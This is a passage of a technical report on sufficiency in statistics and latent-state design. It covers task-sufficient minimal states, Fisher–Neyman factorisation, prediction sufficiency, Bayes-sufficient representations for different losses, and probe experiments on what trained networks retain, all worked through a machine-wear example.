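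They define a latent state Z = g(W) as *task-sufficient* if Y^τ is independent of W given X and Z, for every task on the list. This is sufficiency given the observation, applied to several outcomes at once. To find the smallest such state, they treat two worlds as equivalent when no task could tell them apart:

w ~ w′ if O(w) = O(w′), and Y^τ has the same distribution given w as given w′, for every τ.

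The minimal state Z* is the label of the equivalence class. Appendix A.1 of their paper writes it out explicitly as

Z* = (X, the distribution of Y^τ given W, for every τ).

The heat example has six worlds, one for each combination of wear and reading. With breakdown as the only task, their labels are (x1, 0.6), (x1, 0.05), (x2, 0.6), (x2, 0.30), (x3, 0.6) and (x3, 0.05). All six labels are different, so no two worlds merge. If the machines also came in red and blue, there would be twelve worlds, and each red one would merge with its blue counterpart.

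Z* is task-sufficient because the label contains the distribution of each target, so one can read the answer off it. The proof that it is minimal takes any other task-sufficient state S. By definition, X and S together determine the distribution of every target given W. Collect those distributions, put X in front, and the result is exactly Z*. Hence

Z* = h(X, S) for some function h,

except on a set of worlds with probability zero (for an infinite list of tasks, this is straightforward if the list is countable). Among the worlds that produce a given observation, then, S has to keep apart any two that Z* keeps apart. It may also draw distinctions that Z* doesn't.

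Every other task-sufficient state refines Z* among the worlds that produce a given observation, but not necessarily across all worlds. In the heat example, wear is task-sufficient and has two values, whereas Z* has six, and wear determines Z* only together with the reading. The unqualified statement in the paper's main text that every other task-sufficient state refines Z* therefore wrongly suggests that Z* has the fewest values overall.

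In practice nobody has a list of complete world states, so Wang and Zhang work from a finite catalogue of labels, such as eight combinations of source and boundary type for a shallow-water simulation. They merge two labels if, for almost every observation, every target has the same distribution under both. They prove in Appendix A.3 that this is the coarsest merging that preserves sufficiency given the observation. If another sufficient merging combines two labels, then for almost every observation both labels must give the same distribution as the merged label, and therefore the same distribution as each other, so their rule merges them too. The proof assumes that every label can occur with every observation, since otherwise some of the distributions to compare would not exist.

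The posterior probability of a merged label is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the labels in its group. If the owner's catalogue lists worn and sound machines in red and blue, the posterior probability of "worn" is the posterior probability of "worn, red" plus that of "worn, blue".

Merging too little is safe but takes more computation than necessary. In one of Wang and Zhang's tests, ignoring an irrelevant factor cut the number of simulations needed for a given accuracy from 79,400 to 30,400. Merging too much is worse, because no calculation on the labels can recover a distinction the catalogue doesn't make. If "sound" covers both hot and cool rooms and the simulator doesn't receive the reading, someone has to add that distinction to the catalogue or give up the breakdown task. Wang and Zhang choose their catalogues using the known equations that generated the data, and leave open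 how to find a minimal state from data alone.

### When the latent state contains the observation

The first coordinate of Z* is X itself. After the decision maker sees x, the posterior over Z* assigns probability 1 to x in that coordinate, so x can be recovered from the posterior. Wang and Zhang correctly state in their main text that Bayes actions depend on the observation only through this posterior, but the same is true of every function of x. Two different observations never share a posterior over Z*, so the decision maker can never use this result to treat them as one.

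Even in the original machine example, where x1 and x2 have the same consequences, the posteriors over Z* differ, because one is over worlds with reading x1 and the other is over worlds with reading x2. The owner could ignore this difference because both readings give the same posterior over wear.

Appendix A.2 of the paper acknowledges that the distributions of the targets and the state-conditional losses depend on x because the minimal state contains the observation. The paper's simulator also receives both x_t and π_t, and the paper states that the theory guarantees reuse of "the object (x_t, π_t)", where t is time. The claim is therefore about this pair. Once x is fixed, the only remaining uncertainty that matters for the listed tasks is which equivalence class the world is in, and π_t is the posterior over what x leaves undetermined.

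A posterior can also reveal the observation by accident. Suppose a worn machine showed x1 with probability 0.12 and x2 with probability 0.08, instead of 0.125 and 0.075. The posterior probability of wear would then be 5.7% after x1 and 6.3% after x2. In the heat example, a rule that repairs at exactly 6.3% and runs at 5.7% would be optimal, but only because the two posteriors identify the reading. A 6.3% chance of wear does not itself justify repair when the threshold is 27%, and the formula with a fixed ρ(a, z) would still give the wrong expected loss.

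The stronger claim is true if we drop the first coordinate of Z* and keep only V, the list of target distributions. Given V, every target is independent of W and so, by decomposition, of X. The posterior over V therefore suffices without x. In the original example, V takes two values, 0.6 for a worn machine and 0.05 for a sound one. In the heat example, it takes three values, 0.6 for a worn machine, 0.30 for a sound, hot one and 0.05 for a sound, cool one. Heat doesn't change a worn machine's breakdown probability, so the four-state repair makes one more distinction than the breakdown task needs.

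Keeping x makes sense in Wang and Zhang's application because one of the targets is the future of the visible field, which starts from the present field. Almost any two snapshots lead to different futures, so V would have to contain nearly everything in x. A snapshot of the water's height plus a posterior over eight source and boundary types is far easier to handle than a distribution over possible distributions of futures. V is the better choice when the outcome depends directly on x only slightly or not at all, as with the owner's gauge.

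### From the whole world to the outcome itself

At one extreme, the latent state can be the full world state W. Once W is known, an observation adds no information, because it is part of W, so the posterior over W is sufficient for every task. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that, for repeated decisions, an exact posterior over the complete hidden state, together with a known model, is enough to compute optimal values for any reward defined on that state. The drawback is the size of the posterior, as with the 12,500 entries for the underwater vehicle.

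At the other extreme, the latent state can be the outcome itself, and screening-off then holds automatically. The posterior is the predictive distribution P(y | x), and the state-conditional loss ρ(a, y) is ℓ(a, y). *Task-Sufficient Contraction* (Armstrong, 2026) studies summaries that one machine can pass to another, and uses the predictive distribution as the one that preserves all the information X contains about Y. In the heat example, this distribution reduces to a single probability each morning (8.2%, 31.8% or 32.5%), and the owner repairs when it exceeds 20%.

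That number is not sufficient for other questions. x2 and x3 are almost interchangeable for predicting breakdowns, because their predictive probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. But a dealer who wants to buy the machine cares about wear, and the probability of wear is 1/17 given x2 and 1/2 given x3.

| Latent state in the heat example | Number of values | Posterior after x1 and x2 | Screens off the reading for breakdowns? | Screens off the reading for wear? |
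|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear and reading (the full world) | 6 | different | yes | yes |
| Worn, sound-and-hot, sound-and-cool | 3 | different | yes | yes |
| Breakdown or no breakdown | 2 | different | yes | no |
| Worn or sound | 2 | same | no | yes |

The last two states are the same size, and each is sufficient for one task but too coarse for the other. The three-value state is sufficient for both, but not for a question about the room's temperature, because "worn" covers both hot and cool rooms. The three-value state also preserves a distinction that the breakdown probability loses. A posterior of 1/12 on worn and 11/12 on sound-and-hot gives a breakdown probability of 32.5%, the same as an even split between worn and sound-and-cool. Wang and Zhang show more generally that if two posteriors give every action the same expected loss on every training task, no objective built from those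 tasks can separate them, even when a later task does. Training only on breakdown prediction would not reward a model for distinguishing a machine that is probably sound from one that is as likely as not worn.

### Sufficient for which tasks?

A latent state can be called sufficient only for specified tasks. Armstrong takes a forecast of average wind speed to be sufficient for deciding whether to shut down a wind turbine in high winds, but the same forecast isn't enough to predict whether one gust will dislodge a roof tile from a particular building. The monograph *Physical AI* gives similar cases. A logo doesn't matter for predicting whether a cup will spill, but it may be essential for identifying a chemical reagent. A rough temperature range is enough to decide whether an object is safe to touch but useless for precision measurement. The monograph therefore calls for stating the list of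 questions, the tolerance and the time horizon before describing a state as sufficient.

Predicting what the sensors will show next is only one task, and Kim points out that a state can be good enough for it and still lack distinctions that affect reward. For example, the owner's oil level affects reward, but the gauge never responds to it. A model trained to predict gauge readings could leave out the oil level without making its predictions worse, but it would then not help the owner decide when to top up the oil.

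The list also has to cover the available actions. Suppose a worn belt and a worn bearing each cause a breakdown with probability 0.6 when the machine runs, but the repair fixes only the belt. The two faults are equivalent for predicting what happens when nobody intervenes, but they must stay separate for an owner deciding whether to pay for the repair. Wang and Zhang's construction can handle this if the targets include the outcome under each action.

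The construction also imposes its condition on each target separately, so it can merge worlds that differ only in how the targets occur together. Suppose two machines break down together on half of all days in one world, and take turns in another, so that exactly one breaks down each day. Each machine's breakdown probability is 1/2 in both worlds, so the construction merges the worlds if the owner lists the two breakdowns as separate targets. An owner deciding whether to stock one spare part or two needs to tell the worlds apart, and so has to declare the pair of breakdowns as a single target.

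One reason not to store all the evidence is that it can take more memory than the task requires. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example in which the evidence is two independent fair coin flips, B and C, and the only task is to predict B. One memory stores C exactly, along with a copy of B that is wrong with probability q. Another stores only the unreliable copy of B. Both predict B with the same error rate, but if q is 0.11, the first holds about 1.5 bits of information about the evidence and the second about 0.5. The extra bit is about C and doesn't help predict B. If someone later asks about C, however, the second memory allows only a guess.

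When the list of tasks is unlimited, a finite memory may be unable to keep everything relevant. Soltanalian describes a world with infinitely many independent fair bits, any of which a future question might concern. Even if each bit is easy to observe, no finite summary works uniformly well for all the questions. With finitely many states and observations, a summary can keep everything relevant, but the requirement is strict. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (2026) considers summaries of the data that must preserve the lowest expected loss in every finite decision problem about an unknown parameter, and proves that these are exactly the classical sufficient statistics.

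## How does this relate to sufficient statistics?

A *sufficient statistic* is a function T of the data that contains all the data's information about an unknown parameter θ. A sufficient latent state is a hidden variable that satisfies screening-off, which means that if we knew its value, the data would add no information about the outcome. Anyone who has the data can calculate T, but the decision maker only ever has a probability distribution over the latent state.

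In the machine example, θ is the machine's wear, which is also the latent state. Suppose someone replaces the gauge with a warning light that comes on for x3 and stays off for x1 and x2. The owner can see the light, which is a sufficient statistic for wear, but not the wear itself.

The posterior is a function of the data, so it is a statistic. When θ has finitely many possible values, the posterior is the coarsest sufficient statistic.

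### Fisher's definition and the factorisation

R. A. Fisher introduced the idea in 1922. According to *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), a chapter of lecture notes, Fisher called a statistic sufficient when nothing else calculated from the same sample gives additional information about the parameter. The modern definition is that the distribution of the data given T is the same for every value of the parameter:

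p(x | T(x) = t, θ) = p(x | t).

When the light is off, the reading is either x1 or x2. The probability that it is x1 is 0.125/0.2 = 0.625 on a worn machine and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 on a sound one, so the owner would learn nothing more about wear by finding out which it is.

This also means that someone who sees only the light can generate readings with the same distribution as real ones, whether the machine is worn or sound. When the light is off, they write down x1 with probability 0.625 and x2 otherwise, and when it is on, they write down x3. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) calls this ability to simulate the data the operational definition of sufficiency.

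The *Fisher–Neyman factorisation* is usually easier to check. T is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into two factors,

p(x | θ) = g(θ, T(x)) h(x),

where g depends on the data only through T and h does not depend on θ. For discrete data the proof is short. If T is sufficient, then p(x | θ) = p(T(x) | θ) p(x | T(x)), which is a factorisation of the required form. Conversely, suppose the factorisation holds, and let H(t) be the sum of h over all data sets with T = t. Then p(t | θ) = g(θ, t) H(t), and dividing gives

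p(x | t, θ) = h(x) / H(t),

which does not contain θ. Jerzy Neyman gave a first version of the theorem in 1935, and Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage proved a general one in 1949. The general version requires a *dominated* family, meaning that all the distributions have densities relative to one common (σ-finite) measure. Most families in everyday statistics satisfy this.

*Sufficiency and Estimation* works through an example with n independent measurements from a gamma distribution, which has density x^(θ−1) e^(−x) / Γ(θ) for positive x. Multiplying the n densities gives

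(x₁x₂⋯xₙ)^(θ−1) / Γ(θ)ⁿ × e^(−(x₁ + ⋯ + xₙ)).

The factor containing θ depends on the data only through their product, so the product is sufficient. The sum appears only in a factor without θ.

The posterior then depends on the data only through T, for any prior p(θ). Put the factorisation into Bayes' theorem and cancel h(x):

π(θ | x) = p(θ) g(θ, T(x)) h(x) / Σ_θ′ p(θ′) g(θ′, T(x)) h(x)

= p(θ) g(θ, T(x)) / Σ_θ′ p(θ′) g(θ′, T(x)).

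For a continuous parameter, an integral replaces the sum. In the machine example, h is 0.625 for x1, 0.375 for x2 and 1 for x3. Because x1 and x2 differ only in h, both give a posterior of 1/17.

Which statistics are sufficient depends on the model. If the gamma distribution's scale were also unknown, the statistician would need the sum of the measurements as well as the product. For independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest draw is sufficient. If both ends are unknown, the statistician has to keep the smallest draw too. A statistician who assumes only that the draws are independent and come from a common distribution on the real line has to keep all the values, but not their order.

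### The posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic

The full data set is always sufficient, so a statistic can be sufficient without discarding anything. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. If any sufficient statistic gives two data sets the same value, the minimal one does too, so it discards as much as possible while remaining sufficient.

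Suppose θ has finitely many possible values and the prior gives each of them positive probability. Let m(x) = Σ_θ p(θ) p(x | θ) be the overall probability of the data. Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives

p(x | θ) = [π(θ | x) / p(θ)] × m(x).

This is a Fisher–Neyman factorisation, because the bracket depends on the data only through the posterior and m(x) doesn't depend on θ. The posterior is therefore sufficient. It is also minimal, because the previous calculation showed that it is a function of every sufficient statistic T.

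The same rearrangement shows how to read likelihood ratios off the posterior:

p(x | θ) / p(x | θ′) = [π(θ | x) / p(θ)] / [π(θ′ | x) / p(θ′)].

For both x1 and x2, this recovers the likelihood ratio of 1/4 from the posterior of 1/17. Two data sets give the same posterior exactly when their lists of likelihoods are proportional. The lists for the two readings, (0.125, 0.5) and (0.075, 0.3), are proportional.

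The prior must give every value positive probability. An owner who is certain that the machine is sound has the same posterior after every reading, and a constant is not a sufficient statistic. Switching between priors that meet this condition can change the posteriors, but not which data sets share one. For example, if half of all machines were worn, the posterior would be 0.2 after x1 and x2 and 0.8 after x3, so the owner would still group x1 with x2 and keep x3 separate.

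*Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (2025) proves a similar result in Bayesian statistics for infinitely many parameter values. Under its definition, a statistic is Bayes sufficient if the posterior depends on the data only through that statistic. The posterior is then minimal among Bayes sufficient statistics, except on a collection of data sets with total probability zero. This nearly follows from the definition, because any statistic that determines the posterior must take different values for data sets with different posteriors.

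A minimal sufficient statistic need not be small. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* points out that if no two possible data sets have proportional likelihoods, every sufficient statistic takes a different value for each data set, so it can only relabel them. One example is the slightly altered gauge from the previous section, which gives x1 and x2 different posteriors. The light would not be sufficient for that gauge.

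### Rules based on a statistic

The argument so far has not used a loss function. The link to decisions goes back to *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions* (Bahadur, 1954), which shows that, under general conditions, a statistician can base decisions on a sufficient statistic alone. The paper also extends this result to sequential experiments, where the statistician decides when to stop collecting data.

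*Sufficiency and Estimation* gives a version that requires the family of distributions to be dominated and the data to take values in a standard space, such as a Euclidean space. Then, for any measurable loss and any decision rule based on the full data, some rule based on T has exactly the same expected loss for every θ. The rule based on T may have to randomise. The result doesn't involve a prior, so it also applies when statisticians don't use one.

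The proof uses the invented readings. Suppose an owner with the full gauge repairs after x1 and x3 and runs the machine after x2. This is a poor rule, but someone who sees only the light can copy it. They repair when the light is on. When it is off, they invent a reading and follow the rule, so they repair with probability 0.625.

| Machine | Probability of running, full gauge | Probability of running, light only | Expected loss of either rule |
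|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | 0.075 | 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075 | 23 |
| Sound | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 | 15.5 |

An owner who uses only the light and doesn't randomise has four possible rules. None of them does as well on both kinds of machine as the rule with expected losses of 23 on worn machines and 15.5 on sound ones. But an owner with a prior only needs to do at least as well on average, and repairing exactly when the light is on does so, with an average loss of 12 against 17 for the other rule.

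The converse requires extra conditions. A class of rules is *essentially complete* if, for any rule, some rule in the class has an expected loss at least as low for every θ. Bahadur (1955), in *A Characterization of Sufficiency*, proved that when a decision problem satisfies certain structural conditions, as many estimation problems do, the rules based on T are essentially complete if and only if T is sufficient.

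Some such conditions are necessary because losing information can make no difference in an easy decision problem. If a repair cost 70, running the machine would be better even if the owner knew it was worn, because running a worn machine costs 60. "Always run" would then beat every other rule, so an owner who replaced the gauge reading with a constant would lose nothing, even though a constant is not sufficient for wear.

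*Statistical reduction before the target is known* avoids structural conditions by considering every finite decision problem at once. It also shows that testing a statistic under a single prior is enough if that prior gives every θ positive probability. Changing the prior from p to q has the same effect as multiplying the loss at each θ by q(θ)/p(θ), and the theorem already covers the rescaled loss.

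### Sufficient for every prior, but not in the classical sense

A statistic T is Bayes sufficient if, for every prior, the posterior given T equals the posterior given the full data. This definition agrees with the classical one for dominated families, but not in general. Blackwell and Ramamoorthi (1982), in *A Bayes but Not Classically Sufficient Statistic*, found a problem in which "Bayesians, but not classicists, can achieve zero error probabilities".

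The data in the example are an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and θ is the probability distribution that generates it. Under every allowed θ, the sequence converges in probability to 0 or to 1, so the chance that the symbol at position n differs from the limit goes to zero as n grows. The task is to name the limit after seeing the whole sequence.

This is harder than it looks because the sequence need not converge. Suppose the symbols are independent and the nth is wrong with probability 1/n. That probability goes to zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so infinitely many symbols are wrong. In this case, reading only positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on solves the problem. The error probabilities there are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many of those symbols are wrong, so from some point on they all equal the limit.

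A Bayesian can always find such positions. The probability of a wrong symbol at position n, averaged over the prior, still goes to zero, so the Bayesian can pick a position where this average is at most 1/2, a later one where it is at most 1/4, and so on. The selected symbols identify the limit with probability 1 for all θ outside a set of prior probability zero.

But the positions depend on the prior. Some other θ has wrong symbols with probability 1/k at position 2ᵏ and none elsewhere, and for that θ, reading positions 2, 4, 8, 16, … fails. Nor would a cleverer method help. Blackwell (1980), in *There are no Borel SPLIFs*, proved that no Borel function of the sequence gives the right limit with probability 1 for every allowed θ. (Borel functions include practically every function that anyone could write down.)

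Let the full data be the sequence plus a note that gives its limit, and let T be the sequence without the note. Given any prior, a Bayesian can work out the limit from the sequence alone, so T gives the same posterior as the full data. But T is not sufficient in the classical sense, because that would require a single rule for recreating the note from the sequence that works for every θ, and Blackwell's theorem rules that out.

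*Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (2020) works out a version of the example in detail and shows that the gap disappears when the parameter is discrete. In that case, some prior gives every value positive probability, and a method that works for almost every θ under that prior works for every θ.

The decision maker in this report has a prior, so the Bayesian notion of sufficiency applies and the example doesn't contradict the main claim. The example would matter to a statistician who wanted a guarantee for each θ separately.

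### Predicting an outcome needs more

The owner pays for breakdowns and cares about wear only because it helps predict them. A statistic can be sufficient for a parameter and still be a poor basis for predicting an outcome.

For example, a system moves between two states, 0 and 1, switching with probability s at each step. The first state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and s is unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. An observer sees the first five states and wants to predict the sixth.

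Five symbols contain four steps. If k of them are switches, the probability of the sequence given s is

½ sᵏ (1 − s)⁴⁻ᵏ.

The likelihood depends on the data only through k, the number of switches, so k is sufficient for s by the factorisation theorem. The sequences 00001 and 11110 each have one switch and three stays, so both give the posterior density 20 s(1 − s)³, which has mean 2/6 = 1/3.

The predictions differ, however. After 00001 the system is in state 1, and the next symbol is 1 if it stays there, which has probability 2/3. After 11110 the system is in state 0, and the next symbol is 1 only if it switches, which has probability 1/3. An observer who keeps only the posterior over s doesn't know the current state, so they can only guess the next symbol and are wrong half the time. An observer who also remembers the last symbol is wrong 30% of the time, averaged over all sequences of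 five.

The missing condition is independence between the data and the outcome. *Bayesian prediction for stochastic processes* (2012) calls a statistic T sufficient for predicting Y if

- T is sufficient for θ in the model of the data X, and
- X and Y are independent given T, for each value of θ.

Statisticians call this *prediction sufficiency* or *adequacy*, the name Skibinsky used in 1967. In the two-state example, the number of switches meets only the first requirement, but the number of switches and the last symbol together meet both. This pair has 10 possible values, compared with 32 possible sequences.

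If the outcome is independent of the data given the parameter, the independence requirement holds for any T. The standard example is repeated tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Once the bias is known, past tosses don't help predict the next one, so a statistic that is sufficient for the bias is also sufficient for prediction. *Generative Distribution Embeddings* (2025) says that Bayesian sufficiency implies predictive sufficiency, and illustrates this hierarchy with independent draws from normal and uniform distributions. The implication holds in those examples, but it requires the independence assumption. The two-state system is a counterexample when that assumption fails.

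The coin example also shows that whether two sequences are equivalent evidence depends on the model. The sequences 00001 and 11110 are equivalent evidence about a switching probability but quite different evidence about a bias. With a uniform prior on the bias, they give different posteriors, and the probability that the next toss is 1 is 2/7 after 00001 and 5/7 after 11110.

Both repairs from the previous section work here. The observer can add the current state to the latent state, or keep the last symbol along with the posterior over s. When x2 signals a hot room, the warning light has the same weakness as the number of switches, because it is still sufficient for wear but the observer can't tell from it whether the room is hot.

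Järvenpää and Corander (2022), in *On predictive inference for intractable models via approximate Bayesian computation*, show where this matters in practice. Approximate Bayesian computation is for models we can simulate but whose likelihood we can't calculate. The simplest version draws a parameter from the prior, simulates a data set from it, and keeps the parameter if a summary of the simulated data is close enough to the same summary of the real data.

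Suppose the observer of 00001 summarizes the data by the number of switches and can only simulate all six symbols at once. The observer keeps the runs with one switch in the first five symbols and looks at the sixth. Half of those runs are in state 0 after five symbols and half are in state 1, so the estimated probability that the sixth symbol is 1 is 1/2 instead of 2/3. This is why Järvenpää and Corander find that the ideal summary for this method is minimal *predictive* sufficient. But if the observer can simulate forward from the real data, the number of switches is enough. The observer takes values of s from the kept runs and simulates one more step from the actual last symbol, which gives 2/3.

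### Predicting without estimating

Prediction sufficiency requires both sufficiency for θ and independence, but a decision maker who cares only about the outcome may not need both. Suppose the outcome Y is whether it rains, which has nothing to do with the machine. The owner can decide whether to take an umbrella without looking at the gauge, so a constant statistic is enough for this decision, even though it isn't sufficient for wear.

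Takeuchi and Akahira (1975) showed in *Characterizations of Prediction Sufficiency (Adequacy) in Terms of Risk Functions* that prediction sufficiency always guarantees that rules based on T are as good as rules based on all the data. The converse holds if the loss may depend on θ as well as on the action and the outcome. If the loss cannot depend on θ, independence still follows, but sufficiency for θ may fail, as in the umbrella example.

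T must be sufficient if rules based on it have to match the expected loss of every rule exactly, rather than do at least as well. For example, an owner who takes the umbrella only after x3 gets wet more often with a sound machine than with a worn one, and no rule that ignores the gauge can reproduce this difference. The owner has no reason to reproduce it, since the best fixed choice is at least as good in both cases. For losses that do not depend on θ, Torgersen (1977) found necessary and sufficient conditions in *Prediction Sufficiency When the Loss Function Does Not Depend on The Unknown*. They amount to conditional independence under prior distributions for θ.

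For a decision maker with a single prior and a loss ℓ(a, Y), it is simplest to leave θ out. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) defines a statistic as predictively sufficient if the next observation has the same distribution given the statistic as given all the past data. Shalizi uses the equivalent condition that X and Y are independent given the statistic. The derivation showed that the posterior over a latent state meets this condition if the state satisfies screening-off.

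A statistic that is sufficient for predicting one outcome may not be sufficient for predicting the one after it. After 10100, which has three switches, the posterior mean of the switch probability s is 2/3 and the system is in state 0. The next symbol is therefore 1 with probability 2/3, the same as after 00001.

| Sequence | Switches | Posterior mean of s | Probability that the 6th symbol is 1 | Probability that the 7th symbol is 1 |
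|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00001 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 13/21 |
| 11110 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8/21 |
| 10100 | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 8/21 |

Someone betting only on the sixth symbol can treat 00001 and 10100 as the same. Their predictions for the seventh symbol differ because the system probably switches rarely in the first case and often in the second. After 00001, the seventh symbol is 1 if the system switches twice or not at all. The probability of this is the average of s² + (1 − s)² over the posterior, which is 1/7 + 10/21 = 13/21. After 10100, the system must switch exactly once to produce a 1, which has probability 8/21.

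Some Bayesians go further and build the model from its predictions. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) starts with *exchangeable* data, whose probability doesn't depend on their order. For such data, knowing how often each value has occurred is always enough for prediction. If a simpler statistic is also enough, the data behave, under continuity conditions, like independent draws from a parametric model. The parameter is the limit of that statistic as the data accumulate. For coin tosses, the statistic is the proportion of 1s and its limit is the bias. The two-state system is not exchangeable, since 00001 has probability 1/40 and 00010 has 1/60. A count of 0s and 1s is therefore not enough to predict it.

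## How much of the posterior must be kept?

A sufficient statistic is enough for every decision problem about the parameter, but someone with only one decision to make can usually keep much less. For example, if a repair costs 20, the owner repairs whenever the posterior probability of wear is above 3/11, so the owner only needs to know whether it is above 3/11.

### One fixed loss

Suppose the owner replaces the gauge with a dial that reads low, middle or high. It gives these readings with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 on a worn machine, and 0.675, 0.225 and 0.1 on a sound one. The prior probability of wear is still 0.2.

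| Dial | How often | Posterior probability of worn | Expected loss of running | Best action if a repair costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 60% | 0.1 | 10.5 | run |
| middle | 24% | 0.25 | 18.75 | run |
| high | 16% | 0.5 | 32.5 | repair |

The three posteriors all differ, so a note that preserves the posterior has to record the exact reading. But a note that records only whether the reading was high leads to the same actions. If the owner stores many notes with an efficient code, the full reading takes about 1.36 bits per note and the shorter version about 0.63.

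Sevetlidis works out what such a note must contain, given one joint distribution of X and Y and one loss. A *representation* is any function h of the observation, and a *head* c is a function that turns the value of h into an action. Write Γ(x) for the set of Bayes actions after x. The representation is *Bayes-sufficient* if some head picks a Bayes action for almost every observation:

c(h(x)) ∈ Γ(x).

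By a factorisation lemma, a representation h is Bayes-sufficient exactly when at least one optimal decision rule is a function of h(x). If a suitable head c exists, applying h and then c gives such a rule. Conversely, if an optimal rule is a function of h(x), that function is the head. Under screening-off, the posterior is always Bayes-sufficient, but coarser representations, such as "high or not", can be too.

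When the Bayes action is unique, there is a coarsest representation that is sufficient for optimal decisions. It groups two observations together exactly when they have the same Bayes action. Sevetlidis calls this grouping the *Bayes quotient*. A representation is Bayes-sufficient if it never merges observations from different groups, and *Bayes-minimal* if it also makes no distinctions within a group.

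This grouping depends on the prior, unlike a minimal sufficient statistic. If half of all machines were worn, the posterior after a low reading would be 4/13, or about 31%. That is above the threshold of 3/11, so the owner would repair after every reading and would not need a note.

When two actions tie, there may be no single coarsest Bayes-sufficient grouping. Suppose a repair costs 18.75, so that running and repairing tie after a middle reading. The owner can group "middle" with "low" and run the machine after both, or group it with "high" and repair after both. Either grouping is Bayes-sufficient, and neither is coarser than the other. Merging all three readings would fail, because running is the only optimal action after "low" and repairing is the only one after "high".

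Sevetlidis shows that, in general, observations that share a label must all have at least one Bayes action in common, though their full sets of Bayes actions may differ. If three observations have the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each pair shares a Bayes action, but no single action is optimal for all three.

### What different losses require

A loss *elicits* a property of a distribution if reporting that property is the only way to minimise the expected loss. A Bayes-sufficient representation for such a loss has to determine that property of the outcome's distribution given x.

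| Loss | Bayes action | What the representation must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one (1 for a wrong class, 0 for the right one) | the most probable class | that class |
| Squared error | the mean of Y given x | that mean |
| Log loss | the probability of every class given x | all of those probabilities |

Each row has a short derivation. Under zero-one loss, choosing class a has expected loss 1 − P(Y = a | x), which is lowest for the most probable class. (The table assumes that no two classes tie.) Under squared error, with μ for the mean of Y given x,

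E[(a − Y)² | X = x] = (a − μ)² + Var(Y | x),

and the variance does not depend on a, so the best report is μ. Under log loss, the expected loss of reporting a distribution q when the true one is p equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if q = p.

Of the three losses, log loss requires a representation to keep the most information about the posterior. Zero-one loss requires only the most probable class and squared error only the mean, and neither determines the other. Let Y be 0, 1 or 2. The distributions (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8, 0) both have mean 0.8, so a representation can merge them under squared error, but not under zero-one loss, because their most probable classes are 0 and 1. The distributions (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) can be merged under zero-one loss, because class 0 is the most probable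 in both, but not under squared error, because their means are 0.8 and 0.5.

When Y is only 0 or 1, the mean is the probability that Y = 1, so squared error (here called the Brier loss) requires keeping as much of the posterior as log loss does. Sevetlidis gives an example with two inputs where this probability is 0.55 and 0.95. A classifier under zero-one loss can merge them because class 1 is the better guess for both, but a forecaster under log loss must keep them separate. If the inputs are equally common, the best single forecast for both is 0.75, which raises the average log loss from 0.443 to 0.562 (natural logarithms).

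A classifier can't always merge these two inputs, however. If wrongly predicting class 1 incurs four times the loss of wrongly predicting class 0, the best prediction switches from 0 to 1 at a class 1 probability of 0.8. The best prediction is then 0 for the input at 0.55 and 1 for the input at 0.95.

These requirements concern the distribution of the outcome. The posterior over latent states may contain more information, because several posteriors can give the same outcome distribution. Forecasting the latent state itself under log loss requires the whole posterior.

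### What trained networks retain

Sevetlidis extends the 0.55 and 0.95 example into an experiment. A hidden sign S is plus or minus, a hidden level T runs from 1 to 5, and all ten combinations are equally likely. With a plus sign, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the level. With a minus sign, it is 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05. A classifier needs only the sign, but a forecaster also needs the level, because each of the ten combinations gives a different probability.

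The experiment compares three representations, one of which includes an irrelevant variable U with seven values.

| Representation | Number of values | Enough for classification? | Enough for log loss? | Lowest possible log loss | Log loss after training on 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | yes | no | 0.5623 | 0.5624 |
| S and T | 10 | yes | yes | 0.5038 | 0.5043 |
| S, T and U | 70 | yes | yes | 0.5038 | 0.5073 |

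All three allow the optimal classifier, which is wrong 25% of the time. Adding U does no harm in theory, but in practice the forecaster must estimate 70 probabilities from the same 10,000 examples, so its forecasts are slightly worse. This is a practical reason to prefer a minimal representation even when memory is unlimited.

In the next experiment, neural networks learn their own representations. The input is a vector with a strong signal of S, a weaker signal of T, irrelevant variation and noise. Some networks learn to output the better class and others the probability, and each kind is tested with a narrow and a wide internal layer. Sevetlidis then freezes the networks and trains separate classifiers, called *probes*, to recover S and T from the internal layer. The results are averages over 30 runs.

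| Training | Probe accuracy for S | Probe accuracy for T | Probe accuracy for S and T together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, narrow | 100% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Class, wide | 100% | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Probability, narrow | 99.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| Probability, wide | 100% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| None, wide | 86.0% | 34.7% | 31.7% |

Guessing T at random is right 20% of the time, so the narrow classifier has lost almost all information about the level. The wide classifier retains some, although its task doesn't require it. Networks that learn probabilities retain considerably more, but far from all of it, presumably because noise in the input hides part of T.

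The probe results are only lower bounds on what a network retains. In the narrow probability network, one probe predicts S and T together correctly 47.7% of the time. Ignoring its prediction for S must give the right T at least as often, yet the probe trained for T alone is correct only 27.6% of the time. The network therefore retained information about T that the second probe failed to extract. Sevetlidis warns more generally that a failed probe can mean either that the information is missing or that it is in a form the probe cannot use.

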